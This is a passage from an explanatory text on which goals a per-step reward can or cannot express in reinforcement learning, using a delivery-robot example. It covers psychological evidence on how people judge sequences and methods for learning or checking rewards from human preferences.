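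Rescaling also gives each task its own unit of reward. Suppose four attempts at one task earn 1 and four earn 0, while four attempts at another earn 0.51 and four earn 0.50. After rescaling, the better attempts at both tasks score about 1 and the worse ones about −1. A difference of 0.01 on the second task then affects training as much as a difference of 1 on the first.

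## Preferences that no reward per step can express

Some goals that a manager could easily have break the conditions for a sum of rewards. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, looked for such goals in small, fully known environments. They let a designer describe a task in one of three ways:

- a set of acceptable policies, with all others unacceptable
- an order on policies, which may leave some pairs unranked
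- an order on histories of a fixed length, which may also be partial.

A policy here picks one action for each state, and the reward depends only on the latest step. A reward expresses a task if its returns from the starting state match the designer's description. For each kind of task, Abel and colleagues found an example that no reward expresses.

### A different route in each direction

Suppose the robot shuttles between a northern and a southern depot and can take the main road or the back streets on each trip. The manager wants it to use a different route in each direction so that its maps of both routes stay up to date. Two of the four policies are acceptable.

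Let m₁ and b₁ be the rewards for the main road and the back streets going south, and m₂ and b₂ the rewards going north. Over one round trip, the acceptable policies earn m₁ + γb₂ and b₁ + γm₂, and the unacceptable ones earn m₁ + γm₂ and b₁ + γb₂. Each pair adds up to the same amount, so the acceptable policies can't both earn more than both unacceptable ones. Later round trips repeat the same values with more discounting, so they don't change this.

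If we treat the two trips as a sure history, the manager violates preferential independence, because the better route north depends on the route south. Bowling and colleagues trace the failure to temporal γ-indifference, under which placing the same event before two continuations can't reverse their order. They mention only one opening event, but the contradiction needs two. The back streets must be the better continuation after a trip south by the main road, and the main road must be better after a trip south by the back streets.

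Abel and colleagues show in one of their proofs that if a reward expresses a set of acceptable policies, we can get from any policy in the set to any other by changing the action in one state at a time, without leaving the set. The manager's two acceptable policies differ in both states, and changing the action in only one state gives an unacceptable policy, so no reward expresses this set. For the same reason, no reward expresses "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where the four acceptable policies differ in every cell.

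Passing the test doesn't guarantee that a reward can express everything the manager wants. Suppose she accepts every policy except taking the back streets both ways. A reward of 1 for the main road and 0 for the back streets ranks the three acceptable policies above the fourth. But if she also wants those three to be equally good, no reward works, because making them equal makes the fourth equal too.

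Such failures also occur outside contrived examples. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets were inexpressible, and the share of inexpressible sets rose as the acceptable policies became less alike. But Abel and Ho overstate the theorem when they say it applies to every finite environment, because in an environment with a single state, a reward of 1 for acceptable actions and 0 for the rest expresses any set.

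### Places the robot never visits

Suppose the robot never leaves town, but the manager still wants a robot that would pull over if it were ever on the motorway. Two policies that differ only in what they would do on the motorway produce the same histories, so every reward gives them the same value. Abel and colleagues' second two-state case has this form.

Bowling and colleagues point out that this preference violates their assumption that policies matter only through the histories they produce. It doesn't violate any axiom about lotteries. If the robot has even a tiny chance of reaching the motorway, the policies produce different lotteries, and a reward can favour the policy that pulls over.

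*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes a related class of *modal* tasks, which depend on what an agent could do and not just on what it does. Its example is "you should always be able to return to the start state". The robot doesn't have to return, but it must never enter a street it couldn't return from.

For any one town, the designer can list the streets with no way back and penalize entering them, but the list changes if a bridge closes. Skalse and Abate prove that an ordinary reward can express any modal task in a given environment, but that no single reward works in all environments unless the task never depended on the environment. They argue that drawing up the list is laborious and defeats the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is to let an agent pursue a goal in an environment nobody has described to it.

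A modal task doesn't fit Bowling and colleagues' definition of a goal, which ranks histories without reference to the environment. The same trip across a bridge is reckless if the town has no second bridge, and safe otherwise. If the robot's observations include an up-to-date map, the history shows how many bridges there are, and a reward can depend on that. But somebody then has to write a reward that computes from the map whether the robot can get home.

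### Limits and guarantees

Two rewards can express the shuttle task, which a single reward couldn't. We can count main-road trips with one and back-street trips with the other, and accept a policy only if both counts are high enough. Miura proves in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) that rewards with several components can characterize any set of deterministic policies. Bowling and colleagues reply that this extra power requires violating at least one of their axioms.

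They illustrate the cost with a limit on a second reward and four possible histories. Suppose the robot makes two trips, using its fast routine (F) or its slow one (S) on each, and every history gets a score for speed and one for pedestrians' comfort:

| History | FF | FS | SF | SS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Comfort | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The manager wants the highest expected speed, provided that expected comfort is at least 0. An even chance of SF or SS has an expected speed of 0.5 and an expected comfort of 0, so she prefers it to FF, which breaks the comfort limit. If we replace each option with an even chance of that option or SS, the first has an expected speed of 0.25 and the second 1.5. Both now meet the limit, so her preference reverses and independence fails, as it did with the roadworks.

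Her preferences also violate continuity. She ranks the even chance of SF or SS above SS, and SS above FF, so continuity requires some mixture of the first and last to be exactly as good as SS. But the even chance only just meets the limit, so mixing in any chance of FF breaks the limit and makes the gamble worse than SS. Bowling and colleagues reach the right conclusion, but their version of this step is inconsistent because they treat as forbidden a history they had just treated as allowed.

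Replacing the limit with a fixed penalty for each miss does not single out the manager's best policy. If she allows misses on at most 10% of trips, her best policy is to toss a coin between the main road and the back streets. With a penalty of p per miss instead, the main road, with its 20% chance of a miss, is worth 0.8 − 0.2p, and the back streets are still worth 0.6. The robot should always take the main road if p is below 1 and never take it if p is above 1. If p is exactly 1, every mixture of the two is equally good, including those that break the limit.

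Skalse and Abate prove that if a single reward ranks all policies the same way as an objective combining several rewards, then some weighted sum of those rewards does too. A policy's expected return is linear in how often, with discounting, it takes each action in each state. If two policies have the same expected return on every original reward, the combined objective ranks them equally, so the single reward must give them equal returns. A linear function with this property is a weighted sum of the original returns.

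This rules out many natural guarantees. Suppose the robot serves one of two districts each day, and the manager wants the worse-served district to get as many parcels as possible on average. Serving only one district leaves the other with nothing, while choosing by coin toss gives each half the parcels, so the manager prefers the coin toss. But a weighted sum scores the coin toss between the two one-sided policies, so it can't rank the coin toss above both. A weighted sum also can't represent the number of districts that reach a target, because that number stays flat as service improves and then jumps.

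Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank every policy, not just to make the right one best. It is easy to make any deterministic policy best by giving a reward of 1 whenever the robot does what that policy would do, but then somebody has to know the right policy already. Skalse and Abate also point out that programs rarely find the best policy in a complex environment, so the ranking of the others matters, as it did on the cliff.

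### Caution about risk

Some designers subtract a penalty for variance from the expected return. Bowling and colleagues give an example in which the first step is random. Suppose the first parcel is equally likely to be on time or missed, whatever the robot does, and the robot then chooses whether to deliver the second. Each on-time parcel counts 1, and the manager subtracts four times the variance of the total from its average.

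Always delivering the second parcel gives totals of 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, so it scores 0.5. Delivering the second only if the first was missed always gives a total of 1, which scores 1. This better policy requires the robot to know what happened to the first parcel. For any reward that depends only on the latest step, at least one best policy doesn't need this information, so no such reward can make the manager's favourite the only best policy.

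Bowling and colleagues attribute the problem to a violation of temporal γ-indifference and suggest adding the first outcome to the state, but the manager's preferences also violate independence. She prefers two parcels for certain to one for certain, by 2 to 1. But an even chance of two or none scores 1 − 4 = −3, and an even chance of one or none scores 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so she prefers the chance of one. With the first outcome in the state, a reward can make her favourite policy the best, but it still can't rank all lotteries as she does. That policy has the robot deliberately miss a delivery after a success, which is a reason to doubt the penalty rather than the reward.

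A more standard way to represent caution is to apply a curved utility function, such as a square root, to the total. Skalse and Abate show that a reward per step can't express this either when the discount factor is fixed at 0.5 or more. If two rewards rank all endless histories in the same order, their returns can differ only by a positive scale factor and an added constant. So no second reward can have a return equal to the square root, the logarithm or an exponential of the first reward's return.

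This is consistent with the Markov Reward Theorem, which covers the preferences of the manager whose utility is 1 − 1/2ⁿ. Her discount factor differs between on-time and missed parcels, while Skalse and Abate require the same discount factor at every step.

They don't know whether their result needs the lower limit of 0.5 on γ, but it needs some lower limit. With γ = 0.1, rewards of 3, 1 and 0 for on-time, late and missed parcels rank endless histories exactly as rewards of 3, 2 and 0 do, even though no change of unit and zero turns one set of rewards into the other. The rankings match because everything after a step is worth at most 0.3/0.9, or a third of a point, at that step. Rewards within each set differ by at least one point, so the first step where two histories differ always decides which ranks higher.

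### Objectives that discount differently

Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, starts from a person who can work or play each day. Play earns 0.5 and has a discount factor of 0.5, and work earns 0.3 and has a factor of 0.9. Adding the two discounted sums gives:

| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
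| Play today, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work forever | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But by the same calculation, the best plan tomorrow will be to play one more day, so the person plays forever, which is the worst plan in the table.

Each objective satisfies memorylessness by itself, but their sum doesn't. Starting now, playing once before working is better than working immediately. But if a day of play is added to the start of both plans, working immediately after that day is better, by 3.20 to 3.18.

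Pitis proves that this problem is general. Suppose the combined preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and are indifferent between two options whenever every objective is. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi then implies that the combined value V is a weighted sum w₁V₁ + w₂V₂, plus a constant. One step ahead, the objectives' continuation values are multiplied by γ₁ and γ₂, so the part of V that depends on the future is w₁γ₁V₁ + w₂γ₂V₂. If the combination has a single reward and discount factor γ, this must equal γ(w₁V₁ + w₂V₂), up to a constant, for every continuation. That requires γ₁ = γ₂ = γ. Objectives can therefore share a reward if and only if their discount factors are equal.

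We can solve this by letting the weights depend on the past. After each step, we multiply each objective's weight by its own discount factor, which requires one extra number per objective. On the second day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work has a weight of 0.9. Playing again is then worth 0.25 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68, while working immediately is worth 2.7, so the person works.

The first day's preferences then determine all later choices. After ten days, work counts about 357 times as much relative to play as it did at the start. Pitis considers this a strong argument against requiring consistency over long periods, and suggests moving the weights partway back towards their starting values at each step. In one variation, the person gradually acquires a taste for occasional play. A mild version of Pitis's correction accommodates the new taste and still gives the first day's planner 3.105 of the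 possible 3.20.

### Adding the past to the state

The main reply to these counterexamples is *state augmentation*, which adds a record of the past to the present state, as the office robot's model did with the mail's waiting time. As noted earlier, the reward for an event t after a history h can then be the change in utility, with u = 0 for the empty history:

r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h).

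Every utility except the last is added once and subtracted once, so the rewards sum to the utility of the whole history. For the manager with the square-root utility, the first three on-time parcels earn 1, 0.41 and 0.32. For the shuttle, a trip north earns 1 if it takes a different route from the trip south and 0 otherwise.

Skalse and Abate mention an environment where no extra record is needed. If streets branch like a tree and the robot never turns back, it can reach each spot in only one way, so its location determines its whole past. A reward for each location can then reproduce any utility. They don't count this as a solution, because the reward would not represent the same preferences on another map.

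A record of the past repairs only some of the failures:

| Goal | Condition that fails | Does a record of the past repair it? |
|---|---|---|
| A different route in each direction | Memorylessness | Yes |
| Square root of the total | Memorylessness | Yes |
| Objectives with different discount factors | Memorylessness | Yes |
| A limit on an expected second reward | Independence and continuity | No |
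| The best average for the worse-served district | Independence | No |
| A penalty on variance | Independence and memorylessness | No |
| Acting well in places never visited | Policies matter only through their histories | No |
| Always being able to return | Goals don't depend on the environment | Only if the record includes what was possible |

The formula requires a utility over histories, which doesn't exist when preferences violate independence or continuity. A small change to the goal sometimes fixes this. For example, if the manager cares about the worse-served district in each actual round, rather than each district's average over many rounds, every history has a definite utility. The robot then needs to count the parcels delivered to each district.

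Where the reply works, it works for every utility over histories, however erratic the preferences behind it, so the existence of such a sum shows only that the preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Suppose we assigned numbers to rows of joined rods in any way we liked, and called the increase from adding a rod that rod's "length". The lengths would always add up, but the same rod would have different lengths depending on which rods came before it. In the same way, the value of an on-time parcel now depends on everything that happened before it arrived.

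The record can also become unmanageable. Suppose the robot makes ten trips out, each by one of two roads, and the manager wants it to come back by the same roads in reverse order. There are 1,024 possible outward routes, and each requires a different return, so the robot must remember all ten choices. Abel and colleagues leave rewards of this kind aside partly because the number of cases to learn grows very rapidly with the length of the history. Bowling and colleagues add that an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute them.

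### When a small record is enough

A claim that a particular small record is enough can be wrong, so we learn something about the preferences when it is right. For the shuttle, the robot needs to remember only its last route. The manager with the square-root utility needs only a count of on-time parcels. After nine deliveries, that count has ten possible values, while there are 512 possible histories of on-time and missed parcels.

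*Reward machines* keep records like these using a fixed number of internal states. Each event can move the machine from one state to another, and the reward depends on which state the machine is in. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes an environment with two states and two actions in which reward machines can express an ordering of policies that ordinary rewards can't.

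Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, derives the record from the preferences instead of leaving the designer to guess it. For tasks with a fixed number of steps, two histories can share an entry in the record if they meet three conditions:

- They end in the same physical state.
- Every plan for the remaining steps is equally good after both.
- They remain equivalent when the same next step follows both.

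Haskell proves that merging histories in this way gives the smallest record that lets us compute a plan's value one step at a time. If the robot's available actions also depend only on this record, it can, under some technical conditions, plan backwards from the last step without using the full history.

The second condition is stronger than the robot needs to act. If the manager would rank the remaining plans in the same order after two different pasts, the robot can treat those pasts alike, even if every plan is worth less after one of them.

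An agent that keeps a running total of its past rewards can pursue a whole family of goals. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) calls this total *stock*. Suppose the manager wants exactly three parcels delivered, and any other number is worse the further it is from three. The robot starts with a stock of −3, adds 1 for each delivery and aims to finish at 0. The same trained robot can deliver two parcels if it starts at −2.

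Without discounting, and with a fixed limit on the number of steps, adding stock lets the planning method handle any utility that depends only on the total. Ávila Pires and colleagues cite an earlier result that, without stock, the method can handle only linear and exponential utilities. Of the three managers who disagreed only about risk, it could then plan for the ones using the plain sum and 1 − 1/2ⁿ, but not the one using the square root.

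With discounting, the robot has to divide its stock by γ at each step to keep past rewards in proportion to future ones, so the scale of its totals changes over time. Stock is then enough only if multiplying all totals by γ never reverses a preference. The square root meets this condition because √(γx) = √γ × √x, so all utilities shrink by the same factor. The utility 1 − 1/2ˣ does not, because a person with this utility is nearly neutral about risk when stakes are small and very cautious when they are large. Ávila Pires and colleagues suspect that also recording how much discounting has taken place would remove this restriction.

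Endless tasks cause another problem if the utility jumps. Suppose the manager cares only that the discounted total is above zero, and each day the robot can deliver its one parcel or wait. Delivering tomorrow still gives a positive total, so waiting one more day never hurts, and a robot that plans one step at a time can wait forever. Ávila Pires and colleagues rule this out by limiting how steeply utility can rise with the total. The square root's slope exceeds any such limit near zero, so their guarantee for endless tasks doesn't cover it.

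Stock can help with some goals that violate independence. A cautious manager may want to maximize the average total in the worst 40% of rounds, a measure called *conditional value-at-risk*. Suppose each round consists of one parcel that arrives on time with probability 0.8. Half of the worst 40% of rounds are then misses, so their average is 0.5. We get the same number by setting a target of 1, dividing the average shortfall of 0.2 by 0.4, and subtracting the result from the target.

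In general, this calculation gives the right answer when it uses the target that makes the result highest. Once the designer has found that target, a robot that tracks its stock can minimize the expected shortfall, which is an ordinary expected utility problem. But the right target depends on which totals the robot can achieve, so the designer has to find it again for each town.

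## Whether people judge sequences by adding up their parts

We invented the managers in the earlier sections to satisfy or break particular conditions. Psychologists have tested whether real people satisfy similar conditions when they rank dinners, family visits and painful procedures.

### Dinners and relatives

Loewenstein and Prelec (1993), in *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes*, asked 95 Harvard undergraduates about free dinners at two restaurants, one fancy and French, the other local and Greek. Of the 82 who preferred the French dinner, 80% wanted it in one month rather than two. But when they had to schedule both dinners, one in a month and the other in two months, 57% put the Greek dinner first. So at least 37% of the 82 wanted the French dinner sooner when it was the only one, but later when they were also having the Greek one.

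Suppose a dinner's value is its worth multiplied by a weight for its date. The first answer then requires a larger weight on the earlier date, while the second requires a larger weight on the later one. Conjoint measurement could still fit both answers, because it allows each date its own values for French, Greek and home-cooked dinners. But Loewenstein and Prelec found the same pattern when dinner at home replaced the Greek dinner. Most people eat at home most evenings, so the two questions then offered practically the same pair of histories. The preference depended on whether the question mentioned the evening at home, and no ranking of histories, additive or not, can represent that.

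In another survey, 48 visitors to a Chicago museum scheduled one weekend with friends and one with an irritating aunt who was a terrible cook. When the visits were this weekend and the next, 43 people put the aunt first. Only 25 did when the visits were 26 weeks apart, and 40 did when both visits were half a year away but only a week apart.

At least 18 people put the aunt first when the visits were on adjacent weekends but the friends first when they were 26 weeks apart. No constant discount factor fits both answers, because someone who saves the better visit for next weekend must have a factor above 1, which should make them even keener to save it for 26 weeks. Loewenstein and Prelec think the majority's choices are contradictory too, but 25 of the 48 people, still a majority, put the aunt first when the gap was long.

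The clearest violation of preferential independence comes from 51 museum visitors who compared plans for five Saturday nights. Every plan had dinner at home on the second and fourth Saturdays. The visitors chose between A and B, then between C and D:

| Plan | Saturday 1 | Saturday 3 | Saturday 5 | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | French | Home | Home | 12% |
| B | Home | French | Home | 88% |
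| C | French | Home | Lobster | 51% |
| D | Home | French | Lobster | 49% |

A and B have the same fifth Saturday, and so do C and D. If a sum represented these preferences, anyone who preferred B to A would also prefer D to C. At least 20 of the 51 visitors preferred B to A but C to D.

Adding the previous Saturday to the state, so that the reward for each dinner can depend on the dinner before it, doesn't help. All four plans have dinner at home on the fourth Saturday, so the fifth Saturday still adds the same amount to A as to B, and the same amount to C as to D. The visitors seem to have cared about the whole five weeks. B puts the only treat in the middle, while D puts both treats in the second half.

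Loewenstein and Prelec explain such choices by a liking for improvement and a liking for even spacing. Let u₁ to uₙ be the worth of each period and S their sum. After t periods, an even spread would have delivered tS/n, so the amount held back for later is

dₜ = tS/n − (u₁ + … + uₜ).

The value of the sequence is then S + β × (sum of the dₜ) + σ × (sum of their absolute values). A positive β favours improvement, and a negative σ penalizes uneven spacing. If home, French and lobster dinners are worth 0, 1 and 2, and β = 0.1 and σ = −0.3, plans A to D have values of 0.2, 0.64, 2.36 and 2.2. B therefore ranks above A and C above D, which matches the majority's choices.

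The match holds only if spacing matters more than improvement. Loewenstein and Prelec suggest that people like improvement and dislike decline even more, which would make β larger than −σ. But with such values, the model ranks D above C. To follow this formula, a robot would also generally have to keep a record of its running total after every step.

The period people have in mind also affects their choices. When 101 visitors scheduled two free dinners, the median wait for the second dinner was more than three times as long among those given a two-year deadline as among those given no deadline. A deadline only removes options, so it shouldn't make anybody wait longer. Loewenstein and Prelec think people spread treats over whatever period the question suggests.

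People don't prefer improvement in every kind of sequence. *Better is worse, worse is better* describes a small classroom survey in which most students wanted to receive 300 yuan in 26 weeks and 200 yuan in 52 weeks, rather than the reverse. Money that arrives early can be spent later, so the order of payments needn't match the order in which people enjoy them.

### Peaks, endings and cold water

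These surveys asked people to plan, but Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, review experiments on how people judge an episode once it is over. They call the pleasure or pain of a moment *instant utility*, and a person's later judgement of the whole episode *remembered utility*. In most of these experiments, the average of instant utility at the most intense moment and at the last moment predicted remembered utility well, which is called the *peak-end rule*. The length of the episode made little difference, a finding psychologists call *duration neglect*.

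In one experiment, people watched 16 plotless films, half of them pleasant, such as views of a coral reef, and half unpleasant, such as an amputation. Each film came in two lengths, about 45 seconds and about two minutes. Viewers moved a knob to record how they felt during each film, then rated it afterwards. The peak-end average correlated 0.77 with ratings of the pleasant films and 0.69 with ratings of the unpleasant ones. After the researchers controlled for that average, length correlated only 0.06 and −0.02 with those ratings.

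Patients at a Toronto hospital reported their discomfort every minute during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera, and later rated the total pain. The procedures lasted 23 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 13. The ratings had a correlation of 0.03 with the length of the procedure and 0.67 with the average of the peak and final discomfort.

The cold-water experiment tested whether this neglect affects choices. In one trial, 32 people held a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In the other, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for 30 more seconds while the experimenter warmed the water to 15°C. They then chose which trial to repeat, and 22 (69%) chose the longer one. Of the 21 people whose pain had clearly fallen during the extra time, 17 chose the longer trial. In a second group of 37 people, 65% chose it.

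The peak-end rule predicts this choice. On a scale from 0 to 14, those 21 people reported an average pain of 8.5 after 60 seconds and 4.4 after 90 seconds. If 8.5 was also the peak, the average of the peak and final pain is 8.5 for the short trial and 6.45 for the long one.

If every painful moment counts as a loss, adding up the moments cannot rank the longer trial above the shorter one. Choosing the longer trial also violates memorylessness. Both trials begin with the same minute, so only what follows should matter, which is either a warm towel or another half minute in cold water before the towel. Everyone took their hand out as soon as they could, so they presumably preferred to go straight to the towel.

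Doctors produced the same effect in a trial with 682 colonoscopy patients. They left the instrument in place about a minute longer for a randomly chosen half. The extra minute was uncomfortable, but for many patients it was less painful than what came before, and this group gave the procedure better ratings overall.

A customer of the depot might judge deliveries in the same way. Suppose a missed parcel causes 10 units of annoyance and a late one causes 4. A missed parcel alone has a peak-end average of 10, and a missed parcel followed by a late one has an average of 7. The customer would remember the second history as less annoying, although its total annoyance is 14 rather than 10. Two more late parcels would raise the total to 22 but leave the average at 7.

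In *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022) combined the available studies of the peak-end effect. They found that the effect was large, held up across the conditions they examined, and was stronger than the effect of duration.

How researchers ask the question matters, though. Kahneman and colleagues mention unpublished experiments in which people who compared descriptions of a long and a short trial almost always chose the short one. When people judged such descriptions one at a time, most followed the peak-end rule. The experiments also used brief episodes that people could only watch or endure, and none mixed pleasure with pain, so people may judge a month of deliveries differently.

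### Years of health

Health economists add up sequences deliberately. A *quality-adjusted life year*, or QALY, is a year of life multiplied by a weight for the person's health, usually 1 for full health and 0 for being dead. Ten years at a weight of 0.9 followed by five at 0.5 are worth 9 + 2.5 = 11.5 QALYs. The reverse order has the same total, but if later years count for less, the order with declining health has the higher total. Loewenstein and Prelec list this preference for deteriorating health among the counterintuitive implications of discounting.

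Adding years in this way requires preferential independence, which means that how bad a year of pain is can't depend on the years around it. After ten years of pain, an eleventh may matter less than a first year would if the person has adapted, or more if the pain has worn them down. In both cases, a fixed weight for a year in pain gives the wrong total. Researchers can test for independence as with the Saturday dinners, by asking people to compare two health histories that share some years, then changing the shared years and asking again.

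A QALY total grows in proportion to time, while the colonoscopy patients' ratings hardly depended on how long the procedure lasted. An economist who based health weights on people's memories of an illness could therefore give too little weight to its duration. But a 23-minute procedure is weak evidence about how people value years of illness, and people readily agree that duration matters when someone draws their attention to it.

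### Is memory making a mistake?

Kahneman and colleagues regard the peak-end pattern as a bias in memory, not as a reason to stop adding. They ask how someone with a complete record of instant utility should judge an episode, and propose three axioms:

- Adding a neutral period, neither good nor bad, leaves the total utility unchanged.
- Raising instant utility at any moment never lowers the total.
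- Replacing one part of an episode with a part that has a higher total raises the total of the whole.

They prove that these axioms hold if and only if total utility ranks episodes by the integral of v(instant utility) over time, where v never decreases and v(0) = 0. An integral is the continuous version of a sum.

The proof uses techniques from Hölder's theorem about lengths, because episodes can follow one another just as rods can lie end to end. Comparing durations then gives the relative values. If one minute of pain at level 5 is as bad as two minutes at level 3, then v(−5) is twice v(−3). The reports of instant utility need only be in the right order and have a fixed zero, but the values derived from them form a ratio scale.

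The third axiom is a form of independence, and Kahneman and colleagues agree that it fails for events. Whether someone would rather take a strenuous walk or read a book in the afternoon depends on whether they spent the morning playing tennis or working at a computer. But instant utility already reflects how tired they are, so we can still add it up over the day. As with "late after late", a sum works when the description of each part includes the relevant effects of earlier parts.

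This reply holds only if the measure of feeling leaves nothing out, its neutral point is fixed, and every moment gets equal weight. It also applies only where someone has already decided that pleasure and pain are a suitable standard, as Kahneman and colleagues acknowledge.

Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, disputes the third axiom with the example of John, who plays football and has a beer. If he plays football first, he rates it 6 and the beer 7, a total of 13. If he has the beer first, he rates it 5 and football on a full stomach −3, a total of 2. Mitrouchev concludes that order affects the total. The order of the events does affect it, but John's feelings also differ between the two cases, so the example doesn't contradict an axiom about feelings.

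The objection to equal weights is stronger. A man may care more about his evening with his cat than about his dreary morning, even after accounting for how each feels, and it isn't obvious that an observer should overrule him. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought a preference about timing needs a reason. He imagined someone who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays and would choose agony on a Tuesday over a much milder pain on a Wednesday. Mitrouchev asks whether we always need such reasons.

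Kahneman later changed his mind about the whole programme. In a 2018 interview that Mitrouchev quotes, he said, "People don't want to be happy the way I've defined the term". He had come to think they want to be satisfied with their lives, based on what they remember and the story they tell. This is plausible for a career or a marriage, but less convincing for the cold-water trials, since people reject the longer trial when they see descriptions of both trials together.

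### Judging part of a history

Some programs learn rewards from people's choices, so that a designer doesn't have to write the rewards. A person sees two short stretches of behaviour, called *segments*, and picks the better one. The program then looks for rewards that make these choices likely, which requires an assumption about how people judge a segment.

The usual assumption is the *partial-return* model. If R₁ and R₂ are the sums of the rewards within the two segments, the probability of choosing the first is

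1/(1 + e^−(R₁ − R₂)).

Equal sums give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 1 gives 73%.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that people also consider where a segment begins and ends. Suppose the robot gets a reward of −1 for every street it travels until it reaches the customer, who is five streets away. In one segment it moves two streets closer, and in another it moves two streets further away. The rewards in each segment add up to −2, so the partial-return model predicts that people will choose each segment half the time.

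Knox and colleagues instead use *regret*, which measures how far a segment falls short of the best possible behaviour. If nothing is left to chance, it is

regret = V(start) − [R + V(end)],

where V is the highest return available from that point on. Moving closer has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, and moving away has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. With the difference in regret in place of the difference in returns, the same formula gives a 98% chance of choosing the segment that moves closer. When chance is involved, their full definition judges each action by its expected result, so buying a lottery ticket still counts as a mistake if the ticket happens to win.

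Knox and colleagues compared the two models using a task where a van crosses a ten-by-ten grid. They taught workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, that the van earned $50 at its destination, lost $50 if it hit a sheep, and paid $1 or $2 per move depending on the road surface, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

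The regret model predicted these preferences better. Its average prediction loss was 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for random guessing. This means it assigned a typical answer a probability of about 57%, compared with about 54% for the partial-return model. The difference is real, but both models left much unexplained. When Knox and colleagues used the preferences to train the van, both models led to near-optimal driving with a few hundred answers or more, but the regret model did so more often with only about 18 to 90.

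People in the study may still be adding up rewards. Someone who adds up rewards over the whole trip, including the part after the segment ends, will also prefer a van that gets closer to its destination. Unlike the Saturday dinners, which are evidence against adding at all, the study is evidence against adding only the rewards shown in the segment.

The choice of model also affects what a program can learn. Under the partial-return model, a program can't tell from choices between segments of equal length whether the reward is −1 or +1 per street, although +1 would keep the robot from ever arriving. Under the regret model it can, because the two rewards make different behaviour best. Knox and colleagues prove that a program given unlimited answers that follow the regret model finds rewards with the same best policies as the original rewards.

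### When the person is wrong about the future

The regret model assumes that people can recognize the best behaviour. Suppose the manager prefers a segment that ends in an alley because she mistakenly believes the alley leads straight to the customer. A program that uses the regret model, and whose map shows that the alley is a dead end, will infer that she values the alley for its own sake.

In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) propose that people judge segments by *bootstrapped return*, R + V(end), where V is the future return they expect, rightly or wrongly. The program estimates the rewards and V together, so it can attribute the manager's choice to a high V in the alley without giving the alley a reward.

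Their theorem assumes that a reward per step represents the person's preferences between lotteries over endless histories. It also assumes that the person imagines some way for events to continue after a segment, and prefers one segment to another exactly when they prefer the lottery the first leads to. In the imagined future, how often each situation occurs in the long run must not depend on where the segment ended.

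Marklund and Van Roy prove that some pair of a reward and a V then represents the person's ranking of segments. They also prove that in any such pair, the reward alone represents the preferences over endless lotteries, even if the person's beliefs are false. In the pair they construct, the reward is the original reward minus the average reward per step that the person expects. Subtracting this constant doesn't change the ranking of lotteries, because the histories are endless.

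The theorem assumes that the person's goal is a sum of rewards, so it can't show whether people have such goals. The experiments can't either, because they used simulated people. Two simulated people wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a five-by-five grid, but one wrongly believed that the robot could leave at one edge and reappear at the opposite one. The program recovered the same reward from both, although it needed about 15,000 comparisons for a good estimate. It learned faster when both segments in a comparison ended in the same place, because V then cancels out. A designer can also have real people compare segments that end in the same place.

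Marklund and Van Roy show that the method can still recover the wrong reward if people actually judge segments by regret and have false beliefs about the environment.

### Checking a reward against a ranking

A designer who already has a reward can test it by asking someone to rank a few histories or lotteries and comparing that ranking with the order of the expected returns. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, measure the match with the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*. Let P be the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and Q the number that they put in opposite orders. Let X be the number of pairs that tie only under the reward, and Y the number that tie only for the person. The coefficient is

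(P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)].

It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones.

In their example, a car can drive safely, stay parked or crash, with returns of 10, 0 and −50. A policy with a 90% chance of safe driving and a 10% chance of a crash has an expected return of 4, which is higher than the return for staying parked, but a person would probably prefer to stay parked. The rankings of these four options by expected return and by the person's preference agree on five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

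We can also use it on the manager's ranking of nine two-step histories, which no sum could represent because she put OM above MO. The nine histories form 36 pairs. In the table, each set of rewards is in the order on time, late, missed:

| Rewards | Same order | Opposite order | Tied by the reward | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 0 at both steps | 31 | 2 | 3 | 0.84 |
| 10, 9, 0 at both steps | 33 | 0 | 3 | 0.96 |
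| 15, 10, 0, then 18, 12, 0 | 35 | 1 | 0 | 0.94 |

The second set has the highest coefficient, although it leaves three of her preferences undecided and the third set gets more pairs right. The coefficient also weights every pair equally. In the driving example, the only pair in the wrong order is the one where the reward favours a 10% risk of a crash. A designer should look at the pairs where the two orderings differ, as well as the score.

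The options should also start from the same situation, or have the same probabilities of each starting situation. Otherwise, harmless potential-based shaping can change the coefficient, as Muslimani and colleagues prove for endless tasks.

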